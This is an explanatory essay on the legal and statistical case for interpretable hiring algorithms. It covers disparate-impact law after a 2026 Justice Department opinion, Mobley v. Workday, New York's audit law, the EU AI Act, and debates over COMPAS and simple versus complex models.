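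An alternative rule can also look better than it is if it is built from known outcomes. Suppose a court has a year's outcomes for the firm's applicants, and the plaintiff's expert uses them to build a rule. The expert can reject a native speaker who turned out badly and select a late learner who turned out well. The new rule is more accurate and has a smaller gap, but only because it has memorized those outcomes, so it would not improve selection among next year's applicants. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas argue that for this reason courts cannot define an alternative by numbers alone when they have no fresh data to test it on. They also prove limits on how efficiently anyone can search for an alternative, but find these limits weak in practice. A plaintiff who offers a short weighted sum is less open to the memorization objection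 than one who offers a forest, because a model with three weights cannot memorize many outcomes.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) at the request of the EEOC's chair. The office concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional because it pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. In its view, disparate-impact law should catch only practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination, and all three steps of the disparate-impact test should change.

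| Issue | Uniform Guidelines | Office of Legal Counsel |
|---|---|---|
| What the employer must show | A validation study, if the procedure has adverse impact | That the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose; courts should presume that tests are job-related |
| Who traces the gap to a practice | The employer, if the whole process has adverse impact | The plaintiff, from the first complaint onwards |
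| How good an alternative must be | Substantially equal validity | Equally effective, including cost and other burdens |

The second step would become very easy for employers. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential items of documentation that the Guidelines require for a study correlating scores with performance, and calls the whole structure unlawful. A practice would only need to be "rational, convenient, or helpful". The office lists aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks among the procedures that courts should presume to be job-related. It does not discuss algorithms, but a vendor could plausibly claim the same presumption for an opaque score. The applicant would then have to show that the score was arbitrary. Few kinds of evidence would be strong enough, but one would be an audit like the one that found different personality scores for the same résumé in two file formats.

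The third step matters more for the choice between models. The Office of Legal Counsel inserts "[an equally effective]" before "alternative employment practice" when it quotes the statute. In its view, the employer should win where the cost or effectiveness of an alternative is reasonably debatable. Under that rule the call-centre firm could keep its questionnaire, because 800 employees are too few to confirm the drop from .45 to .44. If it did, 40 more late learners in every thousand would fail.

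Plaintiffs can use the statute's wording to dispute the "equally effective" requirement. In 1991 Congress tied the definition of an alternative practice to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, one day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, which the Office of Legal Counsel cites for that phrase. Congress chose the date to exclude the decision. The office can answer that *Wards Cove* took the phrase from a 1988 opinion, *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank*, but only four justices joined that part of *Watson*. Under the Court's 1975 standard, from *Albemarle Paper v. Moody*, the other device had to also serve the employer's legitimate interest in efficient and trustworthy workmanship.

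The constitutional argument draws on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court limited a section of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel wants courts to read Title VII the same way. But in *Griggs* the Court found a violation without intent. The office replies that Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced its written test on the day Title VII took effect, so there was at least a serious risk that it intended to discriminate. That describes Duke Power fairly, but the Court based its decision on the consequences of the company's requirements. Title VII separately bans intentional discrimination, so a disparate-impact rule limited to cases of likely intent would add much less to the law than Congress seems to have meant in 1991.

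The opinion could also discourage employers from looking for fairer models. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that even a race-neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A developer who penalizes a model for gaps between groups has that purpose. The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Court ruled against the city, which lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. But the Court also wrote that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. A search for fairer models that ends before the firm scores any applicant looks more like designing a test than discarding its results. This argument does not protect an employer that changes individual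 scores or cut-offs by race, which Title VII has expressly prohibited since 1991.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the DOJ opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. If they stop, they may miss a gap that a private plaintiff will find. If they continue and act on the results, a white or male applicant may claim that they acted because of race or sex.

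### The position in December 2026

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts or change Title VII. People can still bring private suits (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*). A judge who hears one will apply the statute and the Supreme Court's decisions, and may or may not find the opinion's reasoning persuasive.

Federal enforcement has changed more. A 2025 executive order had already led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate-impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action* describes an EEOC enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 that gives priority to intentional discrimination. A rejected applicant who suspects an algorithm of bias can therefore expect little help from the agency in obtaining the vendor's data,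 which is the hardest part of such a case.

After the opinion, the OPM, which manages the federal civil service, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the rule took effect on 31 July, and federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed procedures.

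The EEOC's own withdrawal from the Guidelines was still under White House review in October. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected an effective date in January 2027, and the agency said the change would not affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines. Until a final rule takes effect, the 1978 text formally remains in place, although the Justice Department regards it as unlawful. If the EEOC completes the rescission, employers will lose the federal instruction to compare alternatives while validating a test. SIOP's recommendations would then be the most detailed guidance left on that comparison, and expert witnesses for both sides would probably cite them.

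States can keep disparate impact rules even if the federal government abandons them. New York amended its Human Rights Law to say explicitly that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects, without proof of motive. Once an employee there proves a disparate impact, the employer must show job-relatedness and business necessity, and the employee can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution*. The DOJ opinion does not repeal state statutes, though employers may raise the same constitutional arguments against them. A company that uses one model to hire in both New York and Texas therefore still has a reason to check whether another model that performs nearly as well has a smaller gap between groups.

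### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He claims that Workday's algorithms screen out applicants by race, age and disability, which Workday denies.

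In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday and rejected the argument that it is an employment agency. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers, who had allegedly handed it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants. In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. She treated Workday's recommendation system as a single policy that could affect all of them, even though they had applied to different employers. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

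The agent theory matters for opaque products because the employer often cannot explain the model it has bought. If the vendor is also liable, a plaintiff can demand the training data and any alternative models from the company that has them. A vendor that followed SIOP's advice would also have a record of the simpler models it rejected, which the plaintiff's lawyers would want to see.

The age claim arises under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which has different rules from Title VII and which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly does not address. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims by older workers but gave employers a wider defence. An employer wins if it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less discriminatory method would have met its goal. An older applicant could not win just by finding an equally accurate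 model with no age gap. That model would help only as evidence that the employer's choice was unreasonable.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using a covered automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

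For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median score for everyone in the data, then divides each share by the highest share. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The audit does not cover age or disability, so it would miss two of Mobley's three complaints.

Using the median can make a gap look smaller than the one applicants face. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by .39 standard deviations, as in the call-centre example. About 58% of the higher-scoring group and 42% of the other score above the median, a ratio of .73. If the firm interviews only applicants above a cut-off that a fifth of the higher-scoring group passes, the ratio is .55. In some circumstances an auditor may also pool data from several employers, which can hide adverse impact in particular jobs, as it did with pymetrics.

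The law sets no pass mark, so an employer with a poor ratio does not have to change its tool. The law also does not require evidence of validity or a search for alternatives. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates on the websites of 391 employers. Employers that posted neither did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgement or outweighs the other factors in a decision. Each employer decides whether its own tool does.

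The city's definition slightly favours the simplest models because it covers only tools for which a computer chooses the inputs or their weights, at least in part. A firm that adds up three test scores with equal weights needs no audit, but one that fits the weights by regression may need one. The definition treats a readable elastic net the same way as a neural network because both are fitted to data.

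### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, whether or not anyone has shown that they discriminate. A provider, usually the vendor, must test such a system for accuracy, examine its training data for bias and keep technical documentation. The documentation must cover the general logic of the algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements. This overlaps with SIOP's advice on justifying the algorithm, but a regulator can demand the documentation and fine a company that lacks it.

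Article 13 requires a provider to make the system transparent enough for the employer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, avoiding automatic reliance on it and being able to override it. A provider could try to meet both duties with an opaque model, clear instructions and SHAP values. The experiments on apartment prices suggest that showing people how a model works does not by itself lead them to correct its mistakes, even when the model is readable.

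Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person significantly affected by an employer's decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. With the weighted sum, the firm can show a rejected applicant that their reasoning score lowered the total by 0.5 and their interview raised it by 0.1. With a random forest, the firm needs a post hoc explanation, and the Act does not prescribe a method. Since SHAP and LIME can disagree about the same person, the employer could choose the explanation that suits it.

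European data-protection law already limits that freedom where a decision is fully automated. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough because she could not understand it. The Court suggested that a company might tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Explanations of this type helped people in John-Mathews's loan experiment see what to change. A company that uses a short points table can satisfy the ruling with one page that is both accurate and understandable, while a company that uses a neural network has to show that its explanation describes what the network did.

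The AI Act's duties for recruitment systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines extend this ban to recruitment, which would have made HireVue's facial analysis hard to sell in Europe.

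The EU AI Act does not require an interpretable model, and neither do Title VII, New York's state and city laws or SIOP's recommendations. European law comes closest, because it requires employers to be able to interpret the output and explain the decision. The Act does not cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so these duties do not apply to a points table that a recruiter drew up by hand. It is less clear whether a regression counts as an AI system, so a firm that fits three weights to its own records may need legal advice on whether the Act applies.

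## Who should have to justify a complex model

The call-centre firm could obey all of these laws and still use a forest that predicts no better than the weighted sum. Rudin thinks the law should forbid that. Tippins, Oswald and McPhail (2021), in *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools*, want every new tool, simple or complex, to meet the standards that psychologists already apply to tests. Campion thinks machine learning largely meets those standards already and compares it favourably with the human judges it replaces.

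### A ban where a readable model does as well

Rudin argues that when a decision is serious, people must be able to find a model's mistakes and weigh its result against facts that are not in the database. She thinks a post hoc explanation does not let them do this, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model, and one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. She also argues that a readable model usually predicts as well as an opaque one when the inputs are structured and meaningful. Companies still have little reason to offer readable models, because they can charge for every prediction from a secret model but not for a rule that anyone can copy.

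She makes two proposals. The stronger one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. The weaker one would require an organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the commercial risk tool that American courts consult on bail and parole. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), she and four coauthors used the records of 6,907 defendants from Broward County, Florida, to look for a short list of rules that predicts who will be charged with a new crime within two years. Their algorithm penalizes each extra rule. With a penalty of .01, it adds a rule only if that lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. It can prove that no other list of the same type does better. The list Rudin prints predicts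 a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no new arrest for everyone else.

On defendants not used to build them, such lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time. The accuracy of both varied by nearly two points between test groups, so the half-point gap could easily be chance. Predicting that nobody would be charged again would have been right about 54% of the time.

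Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, got a similar result from a weighted sum of two inputs, age and number of past convictions. They called it nearly equivalent to COMPAS, which by their count used 137 inputs. A version with seven inputs was right about 66.6% of defendants, against 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

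Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the 137 describe a defendant's needs. It also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested their formula on the same people they used to fit it. Even if they had, it would matter little, because a formula with two weights can hardly overfit thousands of records, and the rule lists did as well as COMPAS on new people.

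The number of inputs matters more. If COMPAS has six, both sides of the comparison are simple, and the result doesn't show whether complexity helps. Rudin partly concedes this when she writes that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it. Her example does show that courts pay for a secret formula that predicts no better than a public one, although the public formulas had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to defendants from the same county used for the comparison.

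Other evidence compares simple and complex models more directly. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of models that predict reoffending, found that logistic regression and random forests performed about equally well. Rudin reports that the organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest told entrants to build an opaque model and explain it afterwards. Interpretable models did just as well, and an additive model won a prize. Comparisons using test scales and questionnaires in hiring mostly give similar results, so Rudin's claim about structured data holds up well.

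It is less secure for interviews and essays, because their raw words are not structured inputs. But she describes neural networks that recognise a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, and that are about as accurate as the networks they are based on. A similar interview scorer would show the recruiter which marked answers it had matched to the applicant's.

The simple rule lists, like COMPAS, wrongly predicted new crimes more often for Black defendants than for others. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who study risk assessment and several of whom work for the courts, point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that some such difference is unavoidable when groups have different arrest rates and the people a tool flags are equally likely to be rearrested in each group. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group are rearrested and 30 of 100 in another. In each group,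 a tool flags 60% of the people who will be rearrested, and 65% of the people it flags are rearrested. It will wrongly flag about 16 of the 50 people who are not rearrested in the first group (32%) and 10 of the 70 in the second (14%). A court that can read the rule list can at least see that it depends on past arrests and ask how far those reflect crime and how far they reflect policing.

Rudin also worries about mistakes in the inputs. She counts more than 130 factors in COMPAS. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error on their form, compared with 6% if the form has six inputs. However, a single error changes the score more in a short formula, because each input carries more weight.

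### The same standards for every tool

Tippins and colleagues argue that an online game or video algorithm that helps decide who is hired is a test, because American guidelines treat any procedure used in an employment decision as one. Psychologists have long required evidence that a test is reliable, valid and relevant to the job, so both the developer and the employer who uses the product must supply that evidence. Tippins and colleagues point out that a random-number generator can cut a large pool of applicants quickly and without adverse impact but is useless for finding good employees. A vendor that advertises only speed and equal selection rates has not shown that its product finds good employees any better than a random-number generator does.

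This position does not favour simple models as such, since a well-documented random forest would pass and a weighted sum with no validation study would fail. But more complex models need more documentation. Tippins and colleagues want to know how the developer cleaned the data, how many algorithms it tried and whether it picked the best-looking result afterwards. A product that updates itself also needs a new technical report after each update.

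They suggest that the validities in past meta-analyses might serve as a baseline for machine learning to beat. That baseline is too low. If a vendor's random forest has a validity of .35 at the call-centre firm, it beats the average structured interview, at .32 before correction, but an elastic net trained on the firm's own data might reach .36. Only testing both models on the same people would show this.

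Tippins and colleagues leave open whether an employer needs to know why a tool predicts performance. In their example, an algorithm finds that courses in theology predict success in sales. Some psychologists would use the result, and others would want a reason first. They acknowledge that others in the field have complained for decades about older tools with no theory behind them, including biographical questionnaires. Still, there is a practical reason to ask. If the theology graduates sold well because one manager recruited friends from his church, the pattern will disappear when he leaves. The firm would notice a weight on theology in a short formula and could ask about it, but with a random forest it would have to suspect the problem before it looked.

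### Human judges as the rival

Campion compares machine learning with human recruiters. An employer can decide what information an algorithm receives, and can withhold the names of an applicant's schools, for example. The algorithm then applies the same method to everyone, and Campion thinks the employer can see what it measures, which nobody can do with a recruiter. If a tool has adverse impact, the employer has to show that it is job-related, as with any other procedure. Campion therefore concludes that machine learning adds no special legal risk apart from some extra steps in a few places. He was surprised by how few court cases there had been by mid-2025, and suggests that future plaintiffs may accuse an employer of relying on human judgement when it could have used an algorithm.

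Some employers can hardly rely on people to read every résumé. Tippins and colleagues mention a company that received 500,000 résumés a year for its sales jobs. At a minute each, one person would need more than 1,000 working days to read them.

Research on criminal justice supports Campion's low opinion of unaided judgement. Dressel and Farid also found that online volunteers with little or no expertise predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 participants, who each judged 50 people. On the original data, the participants were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65% and a logistic regression 68%. But this experiment suited human judges unusually well, because they saw only a few relevant facts and learned after each guess whether it was correct.

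On three other data sets, the participants did worse than both kinds of formula. One covered 1,954 people, 9% of whom later returned to prison. When participants saw 15 facts about each person and got no feedback, the half they ranked as riskier included 58% of those who returned. Chance would have given 50%. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R, an established risk questionnaire, and 80% for logistic regression. Fitting the regression to local data may have helped it. The participants were not judges or probation officers, who might do better.

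Formulas had a large advantage over people, but the best formula was a weighted sum. Most of Campion's argument also applies to a weighted sum, which treats everyone alike, uses only the inputs the employer allows, and is easier to examine than a transformer. A weighted sum can be made simpler still. *Psychological AI* describes a method that predicts who will miss a court date by selecting a few inputs, fitting a regression and rounding the weights. Rounding makes the weights less precise in order to improve the predictions.

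Two of Campion's own points favour simple models. He says the improvement from combining test scores by machine learning "may not be huge". He also describes scoring text with a dictionary, a list of words that the employer picks in advance as signs of a skill. This method needs no training data and only ordinary statistics, and recent research has found its validity to be close to that of more complex methods.

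The saving in the 2016 essay study, an estimated $200,000 or so a year, came from replacing people. Replacing them with a dictionary or a word count would have saved most of that money too, so a vendor should not credit the saving to its model's complexity.

One piece of his advice is hard to reconcile with his claim about openness. Some laws make employers report the results of automated decisions by group. If the results differ between groups, he writes, the best solution may be to ensure human oversight and so avoid having to report them. An employer that did this would lose the advantage he claims for machines, because outsiders could no longer see the results.

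### Who should look for the simpler model

| | Who must supply evidence | What the tool must match or beat |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin | Whoever makes or introduces the opaque model | An interpretable model on the same task |
| Tippins and colleagues | The developer, then the employer | Existing testing standards, and perhaps past validity averages |
| Campion | The employer, even for a vendor's product | Existing selection procedures, including human judges |

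None of them leaves the work to critics, and the history of COMPAS shows why. Researchers could compare it with simple rules only because the news organisation ProPublica had published the Broward County records. ProPublica had also fitted a weighted sum to the COMPAS scores and concluded that race affected them even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks this does not follow. COMPAS scores seem to vary with age along a curve, so a weighted sum with a single weight for age leaves part of age's effect unexplained. Black defendants in the data differ in age from the others, so the weighted sum can wrongly attribute that part to race. Because the COMPAS formula was secret, the critics could not prove their charge and the public could not check the company's denial.

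A critic of a hiring tool has even less information, because employers do not publish applicants' scores and later job ratings. The vendor usually has the data and the staff to fit a second model, and the employer has the ratings. Once the data are ready for a forest, fitting an elastic net takes little extra time. Rudin warns that a good interpretable model can take much longer, and that many organisations have nobody trained to build one. That is a reason to give the task to vendors, who can spread the cost over many customers. A vendor could still fit the simple model carelessly. Rudin expects fear of criticism to prevent this, but that will work only if someone outside the vendor can check the model. The employer can do so if it gets both models' scores for its own staff.

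Campion thinks employers should not rely on the vendor's claims. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer remains responsible for showing that a tool it buys is job-related, and he recommends hiring a consultant for a short review of what the tool measures.

Whoever bears the burden of proof would lose most disputes, whatever the standard, because detecting a validity gain of .03 takes more test data than most firms have. The firm will usually end up with the weighted sum if the vendor must prove that its forest is better, and will usually keep the forest if a rejected applicant must prove that the weighted sum is as good. A ban on complex models where a readable model performs "as well" needs a margin and a rule for doubtful cases. For example, the law could require the complex model to show a gain of at least .02 on people outside the fitting data, and require the readable model in doubtful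 cases.

### What a small gain is worth

COMPAS beat the volunteers by only about three points, but the difference was statistically significant, and Holsinger and colleagues argue that it matters to the people whose futures depend on it. COMPAS had assessed more than a million people by 2018, so three points would be 30,000 of them. By the same reasoning, the seven-input regression's 1.2-point lead over COMPAS would be another 12,000 people, though that lead could be due to chance.

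For an employer, the value of a small gain depends on how many people it hires. If the call-centre firm hires the top 20% of applicants and scores follow a bell curve, its hires score on average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean applicant. Their expected performance is that average times the validity of the score. A gain of .03 in validity therefore raises expected performance by .03 × 1.40 = .042 standard deviations. Suppose the firm hires 100 people, each stays two years, and a standard deviation of performance is worth $20,000 a year. The gain is worth

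100 × 2 × $20,000 × .042 = $168,000

The forest also costs more than the weighted sum. Suppose the firm spends an extra $30,000 on validation, $20,000 on documentation and outside review, and $20,000 a year on monitoring. Over two years that is $90,000, which leaves $78,000.

These costs are illustrative, and the $20,000 is a guess that the firm would find hard to check. The validity gain is also uncertain, because an estimate of .03 from 400 test cases is consistent with a true gain from −.01 to .07.

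| True validity gain | Value of better performance | After $90,000 in extra costs |
|---|---|---|
| −.01 | −$56,000 | −$146,000 |
| .00 | $0 | −$90,000 |
| .015 | $84,000 | −$6,000 |
| .03 | $168,000 | $78,000 |
| .07 | $392,000 | $302,000 |

The firm breaks even at a gain of .016. Its own estimate is .03, which taken alone makes the odds about three to one that the true gain is above .016. The firm should also consider that most studies of structured data found no gain from complexity. If it gives equal weight to its own result and to a prior guess of zero, its best estimate is .015, and at that gain it would lose $6,000.

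Two other adjustments change the $168,000 in opposite directions. Some applicants refuse offers, and if half do, the firm must go down to the top 40%, whose average score is .97, which reduces the figure to $116,000. But supervisors' ratings are noisy, so the gain in actual performance is larger than the gain in ratings. If the ratings have a reliability of .60, the larger gain is about .039, worth $217,000.

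Most of the costs are fixed. With a true gain of .03, the firm needs 54 hires to cover them. A company that hires 1,000 people gets $1.68 million for the same $90,000, and would break even with a gain of only .002. No realistic study could detect a gain that small, so a large employer could have a sound financial reason to use a model whose advantage it cannot demonstrate.

Both kinds of firm should also consider other uses for the money. Among the military cadets, adding more predictors to an ordinary regression raised validity from .46 to .53. By the same calculation, that gain would be worth $392,000, before subtracting the cost of collecting the extra answers.

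### Harms outside the sum

The $168,000 goes to the employer, while some applicants lose offers. Suppose that 500 people apply and the two models' scores correlate at .90. About 25 of the 100 people the forest selects would not have been hired using the weighted sum, and they displace 25 people who would have been. The whole improvement comes from these 25 places, at about .17 standard deviations of performance each. Because job performance depends so much on things no test measures, the new person would do better than the one displaced only about 55 times in 100.

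Rejecting applicants who would have done well is not an injustice if the model is sound, since every selection method does this. It is different if the random forest relies on something irrelevant, such as the idioms in the questionnaire that lowered late learners' pass rate from 15% to 11%. The firm could find the cause with a weighted sum but might not with a forest, and four in every hundred late learners would then keep losing a chance for a reason unrelated to the work.

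The firm cannot fix the calculation by adding these applicants' lost wages to the costs, because someone else gets each job they lose and the total paid in wages stays the same. The reason they lost the jobs is still wrong. A wider calculation would include some losses, however. When many employers buy from one vendor, the same people may be rejected everywhere, and a fault in the model can keep them out of work altogether.

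Human recruiters also cause harm that nobody can trace. If the firm would otherwise rely on recruiters' impressions, an opaque model whose selection rates it audits may well cause less of that harm. Untraceable harm is a reason against the forest mainly when the firm could use a weighted sum instead.

Staff also find it harder to combine a score with what they know themselves when they cannot see how the model produced it. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not take account of how serious the current charge is, and suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who could read the formula would see the omission and allow for it. A recruiter who does not know whether the forest has already counted a gap in someone's employment may count it twice or ignore it.

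### Reasons for the applicant

Tippins and colleagues describe a complaint that applicants were not told their scores, or that a system was using their personal data to evaluate them. They also ask whether it is fair to judge people on things they cannot control, such as their facial features or what others have posted about them online. Their possible answers range from using any predictive data to using only data the applicant controls. In between is informed consent, which Illinois requires for video interviews that AI evaluates.

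Unlike consent, a reason comes after the decision, and a rejected applicant can use it to correct a mistake, prepare better next time or challenge something unfair. To give reasons, the firm would use the weighted sum and lose whatever validity the complex model would have added. If the true gain is .03, choosing the weighted sum costs the firm $168,000 in performance but saves $90,000 in expenses, a net cost of $156 for each of the 500 applicants. If the true gain is .015, the firm would save money by giving reasons.

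The applicant's claim is stronger in some settings than in others. A defendant cannot choose another court, and Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes decided bail. Someone in jail because of a mistyped entry has a strong interest in seeing the form. An applicant rejected by one call centre can usually apply to another, unless the others use the same model. Employers also rarely give reasons when a human makes the decision, so a duty that covered only algorithms would be hard to defend on the applicant's behalf.

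Companies sometimes answer that applicants would exploit a published formula. Rudin replies that if a score measures the right thing, people can raise it only by improving. That is true of a reasoning test, where practice is legitimate, but not of a questionnaire in which people describe themselves, since an applicant who learns that orderliness earns points can claim to be orderly. The firm could publish the weights of its three scores and keep the questionnaire's answer key private. A rejected applicant would still learn which score had lowered their total.

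### A presumption of simplicity

A presumption of simplicity would let an employer use an opaque model only if the employer or its vendor showed that the model predicted better by some stated margin. There is a good case for this rule with structured data, because comparing the models takes little work, the expected gain from the opaque one is near zero, and wrongly adopting it does more harm than wrongly keeping the simple one. The call-centre firm would lose perhaps $78,000 by wrongly keeping the weighted sum, but $90,000 by wrongly adopting the forest, and it would then also find it harder to discover what is wrong with its model.

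The boundary between interpretable and complex models is hard to draw. Rudin holds that what counts as interpretable depends on the field, and cites the finding that people can handle about seven items at once. A vendor could call a penalised regression with 400 questions interpretable because it is a weighted sum. A rule would need a test based on use, such as whether a recruiter can work out an applicant's score from the published formula.

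Simple models can also do harm. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a crude rule, by discarding information, can give an employer a reason to consider group membership. A presumption in favor of the shortest model would encourage such rules. Rudin's condition that the readable model must perform as well as the complex one guards against most of this harm.

The presumption in favor of simple models would fail more often with text, and perhaps it should. Transformers agree with human raters more closely than dictionary-based word counts do, but in the one study that compared how well the two predict managers' performance, the transformer's advantage was only .01 to .02. An employer might therefore keep the transformer for its agreement with raters, or use word counts and lose very little accuracy in predicting performance.

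Rudin accepts that a ban applied too widely could drive companies away from problems where machine learning would help. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for a readable model and releasing it to the public, and thinks such work would appeal to academics and charitable foundations where it serves the public good. This would suit courts, which all predict much the same outcomes, better than employers, because jobs differ and each firm may need its own weights.

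The most serious objection is that a rule for algorithms would not cover recruiters' own judgement. To avoid justifying a model, an employer could go back to reading résumés and trusting its impressions. The Uniform Guidelines cover those methods too, but the presumption would not. In the prison data, going back to human judgement would mean dropping from the regression's 80% to the volunteers' 58%. A presumption that covered every selection method, including the unstructured interview, would prevent this. Employers would then have to show that their recruiters' judgement predicts better than a weighted sum, and on the evidence so far most of them could not.
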